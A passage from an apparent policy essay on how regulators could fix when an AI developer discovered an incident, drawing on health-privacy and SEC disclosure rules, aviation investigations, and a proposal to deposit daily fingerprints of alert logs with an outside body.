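Other fields have narrowed this gap. US health privacy rules treat a hospital or insurer as having discovered a data breach on the first day that a member of its staff knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under that test, a breach might count as discovered on the day an alert appeared, even if the alert sat unread for a week. Listed companies in the United States must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the Securities and Exchange Commission forbids them to delay that decision unreasonably. Both rules still require judgement, but they make it harder for a firm to postpone its obligations by failing to look into a possible breach.

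Investigators have to check the facts against records that the AI developer holds. Alert logs show when software flagged an event, access logs show who opened the alert, and internal messages may show when staff understood it. After the Ethiopian crash, the flight recorders were taken to the BEA's laboratory in France to be read. They stayed in Ethiopian custody, and neither the airline nor Boeing controlled the reading. No equivalent body has a standing right to collect an AI developer's records the day after an incident.

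Until one does, a lawsuit may be the best available way to investigate, though it could take years. California's attorney general can seek OpenAI's internal messages and question its staff under oath, which might establish what the company knew before 20 July. A European Commission request for documents is quicker, but it relies on the developer to search its own files.

As a cheaper safeguard, developers could deposit a daily fingerprint of their alert logs with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters an entry. The outside body would learn nothing about the alerts, but a regulator could later confirm that the log it received was the original. This would establish the date of each alert, but not when someone understood what it meant.

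Legislators could avoid that last difficulty by starting the reporting period at the first alert or the first outside complaint, whichever came earlier. But monitoring software produces many false alarms, and a developer could hardly file a report on each. Developers with sensitive monitoring would also face earlier deadlines than those whose software detects very little, so legislators would need to set a separate requirement for how much the software must detect.
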